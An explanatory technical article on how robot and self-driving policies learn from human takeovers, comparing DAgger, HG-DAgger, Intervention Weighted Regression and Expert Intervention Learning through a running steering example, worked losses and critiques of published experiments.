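# What a human takeover signals about which part of an AI's behavior was wrong

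## What a takeover is and what it leaves in the record

A takeover occurs when a person supervising an automated system seizes control of it while it is running. Safety drivers take over test cars, and operators take over robot arms. Many papers call this an intervention. Engineers record what happened before, during and after the takeover and use the record to retrain the system, hoping it will handle the same situation without a person next time. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) describes this practice across a fleet of 96 robots, whose logs mark whether the learned controller or a human operator supplied the action in each frame.

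Retraining requires deciding what to change, but a takeover only marks when a person decided to intervene. The AI's error may have come on the last step before the takeover or a second and a half earlier, or a cautious person may have intervened before any error occurred.

### States, actions and values

Picture a car that a computer steers, choosing afresh ten times a second. Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains a system by scoring its behavior, has a standard vocabulary for this:

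- The state, s, is the situation at one step: the car's place in its lane, its heading and speed, the traffic around it.
- The action, a, is what the computer does next, here a steering angle.
- The policy, π(a|s), is the learned rule that picks actions: the probability of choosing a in state s.
- An episode is one run from start to finish: s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, and so on for T steps.
- The reward, r(s, a), is a number that scores a single step, say 0 for ordinary driving and −1 for leaving the road.
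- The value, V(s), is the total reward to expect from s onward: V(s) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …], where γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.
- The action value, Q(s, a), is the same expectation when the first action is a and the policy chooses the rest.

The value of a situation depends on who drives for the rest of the episode. The same skid has a better value if a rally driver is driving than if a novice is.

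### Copying a driver

Good driving is hard to write down as a reward, so engineers often start from examples. In behavioral cloning, a person demonstrates the task, and training adjusts the learner's policy to give high probability to the person's action in each demonstrated state (it minimizes the sum of −log π(a|s) over the demonstrated pairs). This is supervised learning, the same method used to train spam filters, except that the policy's actions affect its later inputs. A steering error, for example, changes what the car's camera shows a moment later.

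Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, bound the number of mistakes a clone makes when its errors compound. Suppose the clone errs with probability ε per step in the states that the expert visits. One mistake can carry it into states that no demonstration covered, where it may keep erring for the rest of the episode. An episode of T steps has T chances for such a mistake, each followed by up to T bad steps, so the expected number of mistakes can reach T²ε. For a 20-second drive with T = 200 and ε = 0.001, the expected number would be 0.2 if mistakes did not compound, but could be as high as 40 if they did. This is a worst case, though in some problems the number of mistakes does grow with the square of T.

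The mechanism appeared in forest flights with a small drone. *Learning Monocular Reactive UAV Control in Cluttered Natural Environments* (Ross, Melik-Barkhudarov and colleagues, 2012) explains that human pilots dodge trees early, so most of the training images have trees off to the side. The learned controller is slightly worse than the pilot, so it ends up closer to a trunk than the pilot ever came and then needs a hard turn that appears nowhere in its data. More demonstrations of the same kind do not fix this. In a kart-racing game, Ross and colleagues found that a cloned policy did not improve when the expert drove more laps, because the laps were all alike.

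Later theory gives a worse result for steering, where actions are continuous quantities rather than choices from a short menu. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that the error can then grow exponentially with the length of the episode, and that longer demonstrations do not help. Compounding looks milder with discrete actions, according to the literature review in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025), but in continuous control no change to the learning procedure alone can rule out exponential growth, which is a good reason to change the data.

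### DAgger: an answer for every step

At a 2011 conference, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell presented a remedy called DAgger (dataset aggregation), which collects expert answers in the states that the learner itself reaches. The expert demonstrates the task, and the learner trains a first policy. That policy then runs, mistakes included, while the expert supplies the action they would have taken in each state. The learner adds these labels to all the earlier data, trains a new policy on the combined set, and repeats the process.

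The guarantee improves from T²ε to roughly uTε. Here ε is the error in the states the learner visits, which may be harder to master than the expert's, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert drives from then on. If the expert can recover within a few steps, u is small and the total cost grows only in proportion to T. But u can be as large as T when one wrong action can spoil the rest of the episode, and then the advantage over cloning disappears. Recovery was evidently possible in the kart game, because after 15 training rounds of one lap each, the DAgger policy never fell off the track. An earlier iterative method still fell off about twice a lap after 20 rounds.

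DAgger's data include an expert's answer for every step. If a policy steers wrongly once and then responds sensibly to the consequences, a perfect expert's labels differ from its actions only at that step, which shows where the mistake was.

### Why people took the wheel

Human experts make labeling errors. During the drone flights, the computer recorded the pilot's joystick commands but did not obey them. Ross and colleagues saw that pilots turned too hard because they couldn't feel the drone respond, and labeled late because they were reacting to a drone they weren't flying. In response, the researchers added a line on the screen to show where each command would lead, and let pilots label a recording slowed to a third of its speed.

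Laskey, Chuck and colleagues (2016), in *Comparing Human-Centric and Robot-Centric Sampling for Robot Deep Learning from Demonstrations*, compared remote-control demonstrations with labels added afterward by having ten students teach a robot arm to push one object clear of a cluster. When the students gave all 60 demonstrations by remote control, the resulting policies succeeded about 60 percent of the time. When they gave 20 by remote control and then labeled 40 of the robot's own runs on half-speed video, the policies succeeded about 40 percent of the time. Part of that gap may come from the awkward positions the robot reached in its own runs, which are harder to learn from no matter who labels them. In a smaller but more direct test of the labels, five of the students drove the arm and then tried to reproduce their own commands in the labeling tool. The two sets of commands correlated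 at 0.60 for rotation and only 0.22 for translation.

DAgger can also make a weighted random choice at each step between the expert's action and the policy's. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018), in *HG-DAgger*, argue that this does not solve the problem, because a driver whose commands work only some of the time perceives a lag in the controls and begins to drive differently. In their "human-gated" (HG) alternative, the expert watches, takes over completely when needed, and keeps control until handing it back.

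This improves the expert's actions but covers fewer steps. The expert now provides actions only while driving, and for the steps before that, the record contains only the fact and time of the takeover.

### Who decides when control changes hands

In human-gated supervision, the person decides when to take over. In *BlenDAgger*, Smith, Sun and colleagues (2026) represent this with a switch g(s) that is 1 while the person intervenes and 0 otherwise. The system follows g(s)·π_H(s) + (1 − g(s))·π(s), where π_H is the human's policy and π is the policy being supervised. Their own method continuously blends the two commands instead of switching between them, so an action in the log can come partly from the person and partly from the policy.

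In robot-gated supervision, the system decides when the human takes over and when control returns to the robot. In *LazyDAgger* (2021), the robot asks for help and the person drives until the system determines that help is no longer needed. *ThriftyDAgger* (2021) requests help when a state is unfamiliar or the estimated risk of failing the task is high. It returns control once the human's and the robot's actions nearly match and the risk has dropped below a lower threshold than the one for requesting help, which keeps control from switching rapidly back and forth.

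The timing of a human-gated takeover reflects a person's judgment of the policy, whereas the timing of a robot-gated switch reflects only the system's own estimates of novelty and risk. It is less clear which behavior the person was judging. *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (2025) models the human's decision as a function I(s, a_r, a_h) of the present state, the robot's action and the action the human would prefer, with no dependence on earlier steps. That assumption is convenient, but doubtful if people need time to notice and react.

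An emergency stop is a takeover that only halts the system. The drone pilots could force a landing to avoid a crash. *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier navigation robot that learned to predict and avoid the states in which its user would halt it. Like any takeover, a stop happens at a particular time, but it doesn't give the system a better action to copy.

### One takeover, step by step

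Suppose the car's policy makes a steering mistake at step 60. The person takes over at step 75 and hands control back at step 95.

| Part of the record | Steps | Who drives | Contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous stretch | 0–74 | Policy | 7.5 seconds of the policy's driving, with the mistake somewhere in it |
| Takeover moment | 75 | Control passes to the person | A time and a state |
| Correction | 75–94 | Person | 2 seconds of human driving |
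| Resumed stretch | 95 onward | Policy | The policy's driving from wherever the person left the car |

The takeover delay is 15 steps, or 1.5 seconds. But no log entry marks step 60 as the mistake. We know this only because the example stipulates it, and a learner would have to infer it from the log.

Even the boundaries that the log marks are imprecise. In Kelly and colleagues' test car, the driver took control by turning the wheel and returned it by pressing a button. *AutoIntervene* (2026) points out that a manual handback depends on the operator's judgment and button timing, so corrections often continue into states the policy could already handle. *Learning from Fleet Experience* filters out actions close to the start of a takeover, because operators hesitate or jerk the controls as they take hold. One episode can also contain several takeovers. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues,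 2026), a survey of learning robots, recommends that logs separate the autonomous, human and resumed segments. It also recommends storing what triggered each takeover, the outcome, and both the action the policy proposed and the action the machine carried out. Recording both actions lets a learner compare the policy with the person throughout steps 75 to 94, but not at step 60, where there is no human action to compare.

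A learner can use four things in such a record: what the person did (the 20 actions of the correction), when they took over, when they did not, and, over many episodes, how often they took over (the takeover rate). Silence means every step at which the person could have taken over but let the policy carry on. Some methods treat silence as approval and infer from it a "good-enough region" of behavior that the supervisor tolerates. In the example, steps 60 to 74 are silent too, so naively treating silence as approval would mean approving the mistake itself.

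### A bad action or a bad state

The credit assignment problem, which Marvin Minsky described in 1961, is the problem of working out which earlier actions deserve the blame or praise for a later event. In *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues (2023) define it as using experience to estimate an action's influence on an outcome. They illustrate it with a small maze in which the first move alone determines whether the agent reaches the goal.

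In the driving example, the outcome is the takeover at step 75, but the policy made its mistake at step 60. Steps 61 to 74, including the last action before the takeover, may have been reasonable for a car that was already in the wrong place.

V and Q make the distinction exact. This example uses invented numbers and the reward above (−1 for leaving the road, which ends the episode), and ignores the discount. V assumes that an ideal driver takes the wheel in the current state, and Q assumes that the ideal driver takes it just after the policy's action. At step 60 the state is fine, with V = −0.01, a one percent chance of going off the road. The policy's steering action has Q = −0.20, so its advantage, Q − V, is −0.19, which makes it a bad action. From step 61 the state is bad, with V = −0.20. If the policy now steers as well as anyone could, each action's Q equals the V of its state and its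 advantage is zero, so step 74 is a good action in a bad state.

The same takeover could also have a different history. The car might have drifted, losing a little over 0.01 with each of the 15 actions from step 60 to step 74, so that no single action was the mistake. A person watching might well take over at step 75 in either case. Because the time of the takeover does not distinguish the two histories, a method that uses it needs a further assumption to tell them apart.

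Even perfect labels at every step don't solve this problem. Laskey and colleagues imagine a racing car at a fork between a paved road and a muddy track. The policy chooses the mud and then drives through it just as the supervisor would. It agrees with the supervisor at nearly every step, so its average error is low, but it loses the race because of its choice at the fork. Labels can identify a bad action without showing how much it affected the outcome.

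Corrections have a related limit. Luo and colleagues describe a safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision. Braking is the right response at that point, and a learner that copies it may learn what to do when a crash is imminent. It would be better for the learner to avoid that situation, which requires changing something the policy did before the driver braked.

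## Learning only from the corrections: HG-DAgger

The simplest way to learn from a takeover is to copy what the person did and ignore the rest of the episode. Kelly and colleagues published this method as HG-DAgger in 2018, and engineers still use it. *Meituan-Robotics-0* (2026), which describes a large model for desktop robots, keeps only the human-controlled frames of successful episodes and samples them with the same weight as the original demonstrations.

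### The procedure

1. A person demonstrates the task, and a first policy clones the demonstrations.
2. The policy drives while the person watches and takes over whenever the situation looks unsafe.
3. The person drives back to a safe state and returns control.
4. The states and human actions from the corrections join the dataset. The policy's own driving does not.
5. A new policy trains on the whole dataset, and the process repeats from step 2.

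Kelly and colleagues model the person's decision to take over with a "permitted set" of states that the person considers safe. The policy drives inside this set, and the person drives outside it. This takeover model is Markovian, meaning that the chance of a takeover depends only on the present situation. It doesn't allow for a delay before the person takes over, and Kelly and colleagues concede that the method does not suit tasks where people cannot spot danger and react quickly.

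In the running example, HG-DAgger adds the 20 state-action pairs from steps 75 to 94 to the dataset. It leaves out steps 0 to 74, including the mistake at step 60. The method in effect treats a takeover as an instruction, "in this state, do this", and ignores how the car got into that state. It also assumes that the correction is worth copying, though people often correct imperfectly.

### The risk threshold

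HG-DAgger makes one further use of timing. Its policy is an ensemble, meaning several neural networks that each propose a steering angle and a speed. The networks tend to agree in situations that the data cover well and to disagree elsewhere. Kelly and colleagues call the disagreement "doubt" and compute it as

d(o) = ‖diag(C)‖₂

where o is what the car's sensors report, C is the covariance matrix of the networks' outputs, and the diagonal of C holds the variance of each output. If the steering proposals have a variance of 0.03 and the speed proposals 0.04, the doubt is √(0.03² + 0.04²) = 0.05.

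The computer logs the doubt at the moment of each takeover. After training, the threshold τ is set to the mean of the last quarter of the log, so with 20 takeovers it is the mean of the last five entries. (The printed formula mistakenly adds up six entries in that case and divides by five, but the sentence introducing it describes a plain mean.) Kelly and colleagues use only the later entries because those come from policies that resemble the finished one.

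The threshold τ has no effect on training. It estimates where one can trust the finished policy, which is in states with doubt of τ or less. Kelly and colleagues suggest that a future system could switch to a more cautious controller when doubt exceeds τ. But a takeover delay would probably distort the estimate. The log would record the doubt at step 75, when the car has strayed into less familiar positions than at step 60. That would raise τ, and some dangerous states would be classified as safe.

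### Simulated and real driving

Kelly and colleagues tested the method on a two-lane, one-way road. A stationary car blocked a randomly chosen lane about every 30 meters, so the policy had to weave. The policy received seven numbers, including the car's heading, its speed and the distance to the next obstacle in each lane. Behavioral cloning, DAgger and HG-DAgger all began with the same policy, cloned from 10,000 human-labeled steps. Each then received five more rounds of about 2,000 labels, except that the last HG-DAgger round yielded fewer because the human had to take over less.

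In simulation, collisions and road departures fell faster and more steadily with HG-DAgger than with the other two methods. DAgger became unstable in the later rounds, as the policy's share of the driving grew. Drivers perceive a lag when DAgger randomly switches control between them and the policy, and Kelly and colleagues suspect that this lag made the drivers' labels worse.

The threshold τ also separated riskier starting states from safer ones. The finished policy had 7.5 collisions per kilometer when it started from states with doubt above τ, and 0.6 when it started from states below it. It also left the road 20 times as often when it started above τ.

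In the real-world test, a driver and the policies controlled an actual car with a simulated road and obstacles. Over five obstacle layouts, the cloned policy had one collision and left the road six times, the DAgger policy had one collision and left the road once, and the HG-DAgger policy had no collisions and stayed on the road. HG-DAgger's steering was also 21 percent closer to the human's than DAgger's, measured by the distance between distributions of steering angles. But the published rates imply that the cloned and DAgger policies each drove only about a kilometer, which is too short for a difference of one collision to mean much. Kelly and colleagues treat the result only as a reason for further testing.

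At least half of HG-DAgger's final dataset was ordinary demonstration, so none of these tests shows what corrections can teach by themselves.

### A policy that recovers perfectly and still needs rescuing

*Expert Intervention Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) presents a small decision problem in which copying the corrections fails. The version below has the same layout but simpler costs.

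A car comes to a fork. The right branch is a wide road that leads to the finish with no penalty. The left branch leads onto a ledge, where steering left brings the car down safely with a penalty of 10 and steering right sends it over the edge with a penalty of 100. The supervisor takes over in any state from which even a perfect driver would incur a penalty of more than 5. A perfect driver would incur none from the fork or the wide road, so the supervisor takes over only when the car reaches the ledge, and then steers left.

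| Policy at the fork | Policy on the ledge | Takeover? | Disagrees with the correction? | Cost without a supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Left | Every episode | No | 10 |
| Left | Right | Every episode | Yes | 100 |
| Right | Left | Never | No correction to disagree with | 0 |
| Right | Right | Never | No correction to disagree with | 0 |

Suppose the first policy turns left at the fork, which is a bad action. Every episode then adds the same state-action pair to the dataset, steering left on the ledge, which is a good action in a bad state. A policy that goes left in both places matches every correction, so its training error is zero. It still causes a takeover in every episode because the dataset contains no label for the fork.

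A real supervisor might notice that the policy now handles the ledge and stop taking over. The policy would then keep incurring a penalty of 10 in every episode, even though it could avoid the penalty entirely.

### Is this a flaw of principle?

Collecting more takeovers of the same kind does not help, because after a thousand episodes the dataset would hold a thousand copies of one pair. Spencer and colleagues prove this more generally. Over enough rounds, HG-DAgger can find a policy that matches the person nearly as well as possible in the states where the person drives, but this gives no guarantee about avoiding takeovers.

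DAgger's error bound depends on having an expert's answer in every state the policy visits, and here nobody has given one at the fork. Luo and colleagues write that the bound stays the same when people take over instead of labeling every step, but that cannot be right in general. *Fighting Failures with FIRE* (2020) also points out that learning from takeovers is not strictly DAgger, since the expert labels only the states where they expect a failure.

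But the example fails only because no person ever drives through the fork. A single demonstration through the fork would include the right turn, and so would a takeover one step earlier. Kelly and colleagues' 10,000 demonstration steps serve this purpose. The researchers intended the corrections only to teach the policy to return to paths the demonstrations had already covered.

The training objective is therefore flawed in principle, because nothing in it rewards staying out of trouble. This flaw does damage when no human driving covers the decision that caused the trouble. Step 60 could easily be such a case. If small errors had already carried the car somewhere the demonstrator never went, neither the demonstrations nor the corrections of a person who reacts 15 steps late would cover the decision made there. Gao and colleagues likewise conclude that adding corrections helps only when they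 are accurate and cover the relevant failures.

In *Pixel-UMI* (2026), human corrections supplied most of the improvement in a two-armed mobile robot that folded boxes and hung up jackets. A policy trained only on human demonstrations averaged 7 percent progress on the tasks. The researchers then collected two rounds of 60 corrected runs per task. Adding only the human-controlled parts of those runs to the demonstrations raised average progress to 70 percent, and adding the complete runs raised it to 80 percent. The frames that HG-DAgger discards were therefore worth perhaps ten points more, though each figure rests on 20 trials per task.

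Learning mostly from recoveries can also teach a robot to make recovery motions when nothing has gone wrong. In *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes*, Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) counted these motions in a robot arm. When operators had corrected the robot without a preview of its plans, they mostly stepped in once an error was visible or looked likely, and the resulting HG-DAgger policies made 214 such motions in 120 successful episodes. The count was 21 when a headset had let operators see the robot's planned motion and step in sooner. Neither kind of correction gave a consistently higher success rate, so the extra motions seem to have been more wasteful than harmful. Spencer and colleagues saw something similar in a model car, which learned from corrections to avoid collisions but weaved jerkily.

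### Giving corrections extra weight

Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning using Remote Teleoperation*, infer more from the timing of a takeover. Tasks for robot arms often contain what they call bottlenecks, steps where only a precise sequence of motions works, such as fitting a pod into a coffee machine. They expect people to take over when the robot has trouble entering a bottleneck and to hand control back once it is through. If so, a takeover marks a hard part of the task, and the correction demonstrates how to get through it.

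They also object to discarding the policy's own frames. A policy retrained without them may change its behavior everywhere, and then make new mistakes in places where the old one did well. Their method, Intervention Weighted Regression (IWR), keeps both kinds of frame and trains on the mixture

q(s, a) ∝ α·ρ_I(s, a) + ρ_R(s, a)

where ρ_I stands for the human-controlled frames, ρ_R for the policy-controlled ones, and α for the extra weight on each human frame. They set α to the number of policy frames divided by the number of human frames.

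If the episode in the running example lasts 200 steps, the policy drives for 180 and the person for 20, so α = 9 and each human frame counts nine times. The corrections' share of the total weight rises from 10 percent to 50 percent. In practice, this means drawing half of every training batch from the person's frames and half from the policy's.

The weights matter where the two groups disagree. Suppose that in nine of ten nearly identical states the policy held the wheel straight, and in the tenth the person steered 10 degrees. A policy trained to minimize squared error learns to steer at the weighted average, which is 1 degree if all ten states have equal weight and 5 degrees with IWR. HG-DAgger would give 10 degrees, since it keeps only the human's action.

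IWR trains the new policy to copy the old one wherever the human gave no answer, including at step 60 and at the fork. Its dataset would contain the policy's left turn at the fork as an action to imitate. HG-DAgger only lacks information about the fork, so IWR is worse than HG-DAgger on Spencer and colleagues' problem.

The theoretical case for keeping the policy's frames treats the person as a curator of data. By choosing when to take over, the person shapes the distribution q of recorded trajectories τ (here a trajectory, not the risk threshold), and does so to maximize

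E_q[log R(τ)] − KL(q ‖ p_π)

Here R(τ) is the total reward of a trajectory, and the KL term measures how far the recorded data depart from the policy's own behavior, p_π. The policy then trains on the data, and the two steps alternate. Because of the KL term, a good dataset has to stay close to what the policy already does, which is a reason to keep the policy's frames. The theory does not fix the value of α, and Mandlekar and colleagues chose an even split because it worked well across their datasets.

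They tested IWR on a simulated robot arm that operators controlled by moving a smartphone. One task was to thread a rod through a ring, and the other was to load a pod into a coffee machine and close the lid. Each operator began with 30 demonstrations and then gave three rounds of corrections. Each round had about a third as many human-controlled steps as the demonstrations. The comparison with full demonstrations used the same total amount of human control. The table gives success rates in percent at each run's best checkpoint, which overstates every method's performance.

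| Training data | Threading, one operator | Coffee machine, three operators |
|---|---|---|
| First 30 demonstrations | 58.0 | 52.0 |
| Twice as much demonstration data | 76.7 | 64.9 |
| HG-DAgger | 75.3 | 69.6 |
| Human and policy frames, no extra weight | 74.7 | Not reported |
| IWR | 87.3 | 87.5 |

Each method collected takeovers with its own policies, so IWR might simply have gathered better data. Mandlekar and colleagues checked this by training IWR on the data HG-DAgger had collected. IWR still reached 87.3 percent on threading and 85.6 percent on coffee.

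These results are good evidence that the weighting helps, since keeping the policy's frames without it did no better than HG-DAgger in the threading comparison. The evidence for the bottleneck explanation is weaker. Human-controlled frames were scarcer, and giving them more weight might help wherever people take over. Separating the two explanations would require giving the same extra weight to human-controlled frames from easy passages, which the published comparisons do not do.

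### Weights for large robot policies

Much of the work in 2026 applies corrections to vision-language-action models, large neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot motions. Han, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DexHiL*, trained one to control an arm with a dexterous hand. They weight each frame by

w(c) = P*(c) / P(c)

where P(c) is the share of the dataset in the frame's category and P*(c) is the share they want that category to have. They set the target for corrections to 0.5. If corrections make up 10 percent of the data, each correction frame gets a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5 and every other frame gets 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56. A correction frame then counts nine times as much as any other, exactly as in IWR.

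IWR fills the other half with the policy's own driving, while Han and colleagues start with offline demonstrations and, from each episode with takeovers, keep only what follows the last takeover. They argue that episodes with several takeovers are incoherent and that the policy's actions before a takeover are poor, for which they cite Sirius, an earlier robot-learning system. The learner therefore never copies the mistake at step 60, but it also loses any earlier corrections in the same episode.

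They ran three training rounds, each adding ten episodes per task, and then gave each policy 20 attempts at each task. With the weights, the robot pulled a tissue from its pack 19 times, compared with 16 for interactive training without the weights and 15 for a policy given the same number of full demonstrations instead. It lifted a plush toy 13 times, compared with 4 without the weights and 7 with full demonstrations. The gap on the tissue task could easily be luck, but the one on the toy task is harder to dismiss. On the toy task, unweighted corrections also did worse than full demonstrations. Each correction took about 3 seconds to give, compared with 10 for a full demonstration.

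An even split is a common choice. *Towards High-DoF Dexterous Manipulation through VLA Post-Training* (2026) sets the weight for new data to 0.5 when it adds rounds of corrections, and *Hierarchical Advantage Weighting for Online RL Fine-Tuning of VLAs* (2026) uses a 50/50 mix of demonstrations and corrections as a baseline. The even split is a rule of thumb, and Han and colleagues describe their 0.5 as empirical.

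*Learning to Fold* (2026), an account of a prizewinning garment-folding robot, also varies the weights with time. Human-controlled frames get the highest weight, and the policy's frames far from any takeover get a low one. In the five seconds before each takeover, the weight ramps down to zero. In the driving example, that window would run from step 25 to step 74, so the weight would be reduced on the mistake at step 60 and also on the 35 steps before it, when nothing had gone wrong yet.

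## Treating the absence of a takeover as approval: Expert Intervention Learning

The 75 silent steps that HG-DAgger discards in the running example may also be evidence, because the person could have taken over at any of them. *Learning from Interventions* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2020) uses such steps as training data. Its method, Expert Intervention Learning (EIL), treats silence as approval of what the policy was doing and a takeover as disapproval of what it did just before. The later journal article that contains the fork example adds an experiment with an unreliable supervisor.

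Expert Intervention Learning aims only to find the boundary between behavior a supervisor tolerates and behavior they don't. Learning to act optimally in every state would require an expert's answer in every state, but many supervisors don't need optimal behavior. A safety driver, for example, may not care whether the car runs 10 or 30 centimeters left of the center of its lane, as long as nobody has to grab the wheel.

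### The good-enough region

EIL makes three assumptions about the supervisor:

1. They regard some set of state-action pairs, G, as good enough.
2. While the policy stays in G they keep silent, even where they would have acted differently.
3. As soon as the policy leaves G, they take over and bring the system back into it.

G, the good-enough region, is a set of state-action pairs because the same action can be fine in one state and wrong in another. Holding the wheel straight is good enough in the middle of a straight lane but not at the start of a bend. Kelly and colleagues' permitted set contained only states. Both takeover models are Markovian, meaning that whether the expert takes over depends only on the current state or state-action pair.

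There is no reward function. Spencer and colleagues look for a policy π that minimizes

P[(s, π(s)) ∉ G] + λ·P[π(s) ≠ π_E(s)]

where π_E is the supervisor's policy. The first probability is the share of its own driving time that the policy spends outside G. The second is how often it would act differently from the supervisor in the states where the supervisor was driving. The constant λ sets the balance between them. HG-DAgger pursues only the second aim, which is why a policy at the fork could match every correction and still need rescuing in every episode.

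### Sorting the record

The learner has to infer G from the record. EIL splits the policy's driving at a point shortly before the takeover and labels everything before that point "good enough" and everything after it "bad". It labels all the person's driving "correction". If nobody takes over, the whole episode counts as good enough.

With a 15-step window, the running example comes out as follows:

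| Steps | Who drives | Label | What the learner should conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–59 | Policy | Good enough | Behavior like this is acceptable |
| 60–74 | Policy | Bad | Behavior like this leads to takeovers |
| 75–94 | Person | Correction | In this state, do this |

EIL correctly labels the mistake at step 60 as bad, which neither HG-DAgger nor IWR does. But it also labels steps 61 to 74 as bad, although the policy may have steered as well as anyone could after the mistake. The window starts exactly at the mistake only because the example assumes a delay of 15 steps. With a 10-step window, EIL would have labeled the mistake as good.

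Taken literally, the third assumption would make the window unnecessary. If people took over as soon as the policy left G, only the last pair would lie outside G. Using a longer window means accepting that people take over later than that.

Spencer and colleagues express the split as a fraction α_L of the policy's driving, here 15/75 = 0.2. A second fraction, α_E, accounts for the car still being in a bad state just after a person takes over. With α_E = 0.25, steps 75 to 79 would have two labels, "bad" and "correction".

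### A cost function with one threshold

EIL stores what it learns in a function Q(s, a), with parameters θ, that scores every action in every state. Here Q is a cost, so high values are bad, the reverse of the Q defined earlier. The policy picks the action with the lowest cost. A threshold B separates tolerable costs from intolerable ones, and each label becomes a constraint on Q:

| Label | Constraint | Hinge loss |
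|---|---|---|
| Good enough | Q(s, a) ≤ B | max(0, Q(s, a) − B) |
| Bad | Q(s, a) > B | max(0, B − Q(s, a)) |
| Correction | Q(s, a) < Q(s, a′) for every other action a′ | Sum over a′ of max(0, Q(s, a) − Q(s, a′)) |

A hinge loss is zero when Q is on the correct side of the boundary and otherwise grows in proportion to the violation. It replaces a count of violated constraints, which is hard to minimize because small changes in θ usually leave the count unchanged.

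Take B = 0, the value Spencer and colleagues used, and suppose that Q, which is lower for better actions, is 0.3 for the action at step 50. That step is labeled good enough, so it adds a loss of 0.3. If Q is −0.2 for the action at step 60, which is labeled bad, that step adds 0.2. At step 75 the person steers hard left. Suppose Q is 0.5 for that action, 0.1 for driving straight and 0.9 for steering right. Comparing the correction with driving straight adds a loss of 0.4, and comparing it with steering right adds none. With λ = 1, the three steps add up to a loss of 0.9, which training reduces by adjusting θ.

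Written as one objective, the learner minimizes

E_policy[ℓ_B] + λ·E_corrections[ℓ_C]

Here ℓ_B is the loss from the good-enough and bad labels, and ℓ_C is the loss from the corrections. Without ℓ_B, this is HG-DAgger.

Both kinds of constraint can hold for the same pair. If Q is 0.5 for hard left, 0.9 for straight and 1.4 for right, every value is above the threshold, but hard left still has the lowest. Q can therefore represent a good action in a bad state, which a single label of "good" or "bad" for the pair could not.

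This Q, however, is only a score and does not predict future rewards as the Q of reinforcement learning does. Trouble at step 75 therefore does not automatically affect the Q of the action at step 60. The method blames an earlier step only if the window covers it or if it resembles other steps that the window covers.

### What the guarantee promises

Like DAgger, EIL retrains after each round on the labeled pairs from all rounds so far.

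The guarantee compares two average losses over N rounds. The first is the average of each policy's loss on its own drive. The second, ε_N, is the average loss of the single θ that does best in hindsight across all N drives. The first minus the second is the average regret, γ_N, so the policies' average loss is ε_N + γ_N. At least one policy must do no worse than this average, so its loss on the states it visits itself is at most ε_N + γ_N. Under a "no-regret" training rule, γ_N shrinks toward zero as the rounds go on. Refitting to all the data is such a rule when the losses are strongly convex (bowl-shaped, with one lowest point). That leaves ε_N, which is small if some θ can satisfy nearly all the labels.

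The labels only distinguish tolerable driving from intolerable driving, so a low loss is not evidence that the policy drives better than tolerably. A car that wanders 30 centimeters to each side fits the labels as well as one that holds the center, if the supervisor tolerates both.

Yes-or-no feedback is enough for this goal, just as the labels "spam" and "not spam" are enough to train a spam filter. To place a boundary, a learner needs to know which side each example falls on, but not how far it is from the boundary. Spencer and colleagues conclude that EIL, unlike HG-DAgger, could learn from emergency stops alone.

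That conclusion needs an extra condition, because the bound only limits how badly Q sorts the pairs, and the policy can keep choosing bad actions even when Q sorts them perfectly. At the fork, the policy turns left onto the ledge, the supervisor takes over, and EIL labels the left turn bad. Suppose Q then gives the left turn a cost of 1 and the right turn, which nobody has tried, a cost of 2. The left turn is above the threshold, as its label requires, so the loss is zero. But it still has the lower cost, so the policy turns left again. Spencer and colleagues' analysis of the fork avoids this problem because it adds a penalty for each visit to a bad state, which the hinge losses do not. EIL avoids it if Q starts with low costs for untried actions, or if the right turn resembles something already labeled good enough.

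The hinge losses also have no margin. If Q equals B for every action in every state, all the constraints hold and the total loss is zero, but the policy has no basis for choosing an action. Penalizing large parameters, the usual way to make the losses strongly convex, would make this worse, because with B = 0 and a linear Q this empty solution would be the only optimum. The standard fix is to require a margin on each side, such as Q ≤ B − 1 for good-enough pairs and Q ≥ B + 1 for bad ones, and a similar gap between the person's action and the others. The policies in the experiments did learn to drive, so training did not settle on the empty solution.

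### A small car in a corridor

Spencer and colleagues tested EIL on a one-tenth-scale model car that had to follow a rough path around a rectangular corridor without hitting anything. At each step the car chose among 64 motion primitives, short precomputed paths about 3 meters long. It carried out the first command of the chosen path and then chose again. Q was a constant plus a weighted sum of features of each path: whether it crossed a boundary, how sharply it curved, and how close it came to the nearest obstacle and to the desired route.

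With this design, EIL's Q accounts for where an action leads, which it otherwise would not. An action here is a plan for the next 15 steps, and its features describe where the car will end up. Spencer and colleagues labeled the last 15 steps before each takeover as bad because the car tended to plan its way into trouble over about that many steps. They considered this planning horizon more important than the supervisor's reaction time, which was usually much shorter. They set α_E to 0 and λ to 1.

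Every method learned the straight hallway and the sharp right turn separately, starting from the same very bad weights and one full example drive. Each round added a drive of 50 to 70 steps. In simulation, EIL had a lower error than behavioral cloning, DAgger and HG-DAgger for the same amount of data, whether one counts all steps or only the expert's. But the simulated supervisor was a program with a cost function of the same form as the learner's, and it took over whenever the cost of the policy's action exceeded a fixed threshold. It had a good-enough region and enforced it without delay, as EIL assumes, so the simulation could show that EIL works when its assumptions hold but could not test the assumptions themselves.

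With the physical car and a human supervisor, the right turn gave these results:

| Method | Expert samples until no collisions | Total samples until no collisions | Jerkiness after 24 rounds | Mean distance to obstacles (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioral cloning | More than 1,680 | More than 1,680 | 0.0090 | 0.341 |
| HG-DAgger | 223 | 560 | 0.0217 | 0.437 |
| EIL | 311 | 1,120 | 0.0135 | 0.396 |
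| Human driver | – | – | 0.0114 | 0.675 |

HG-DAgger reached consistently collision-free driving with about 28 percent fewer expert samples than EIL and half as many samples in total, which at 70 steps a round means 8 rounds instead of 16. Spencer and colleagues write that the results on the physical car confirmed those in simulation, but the table shows the opposite for sample count.

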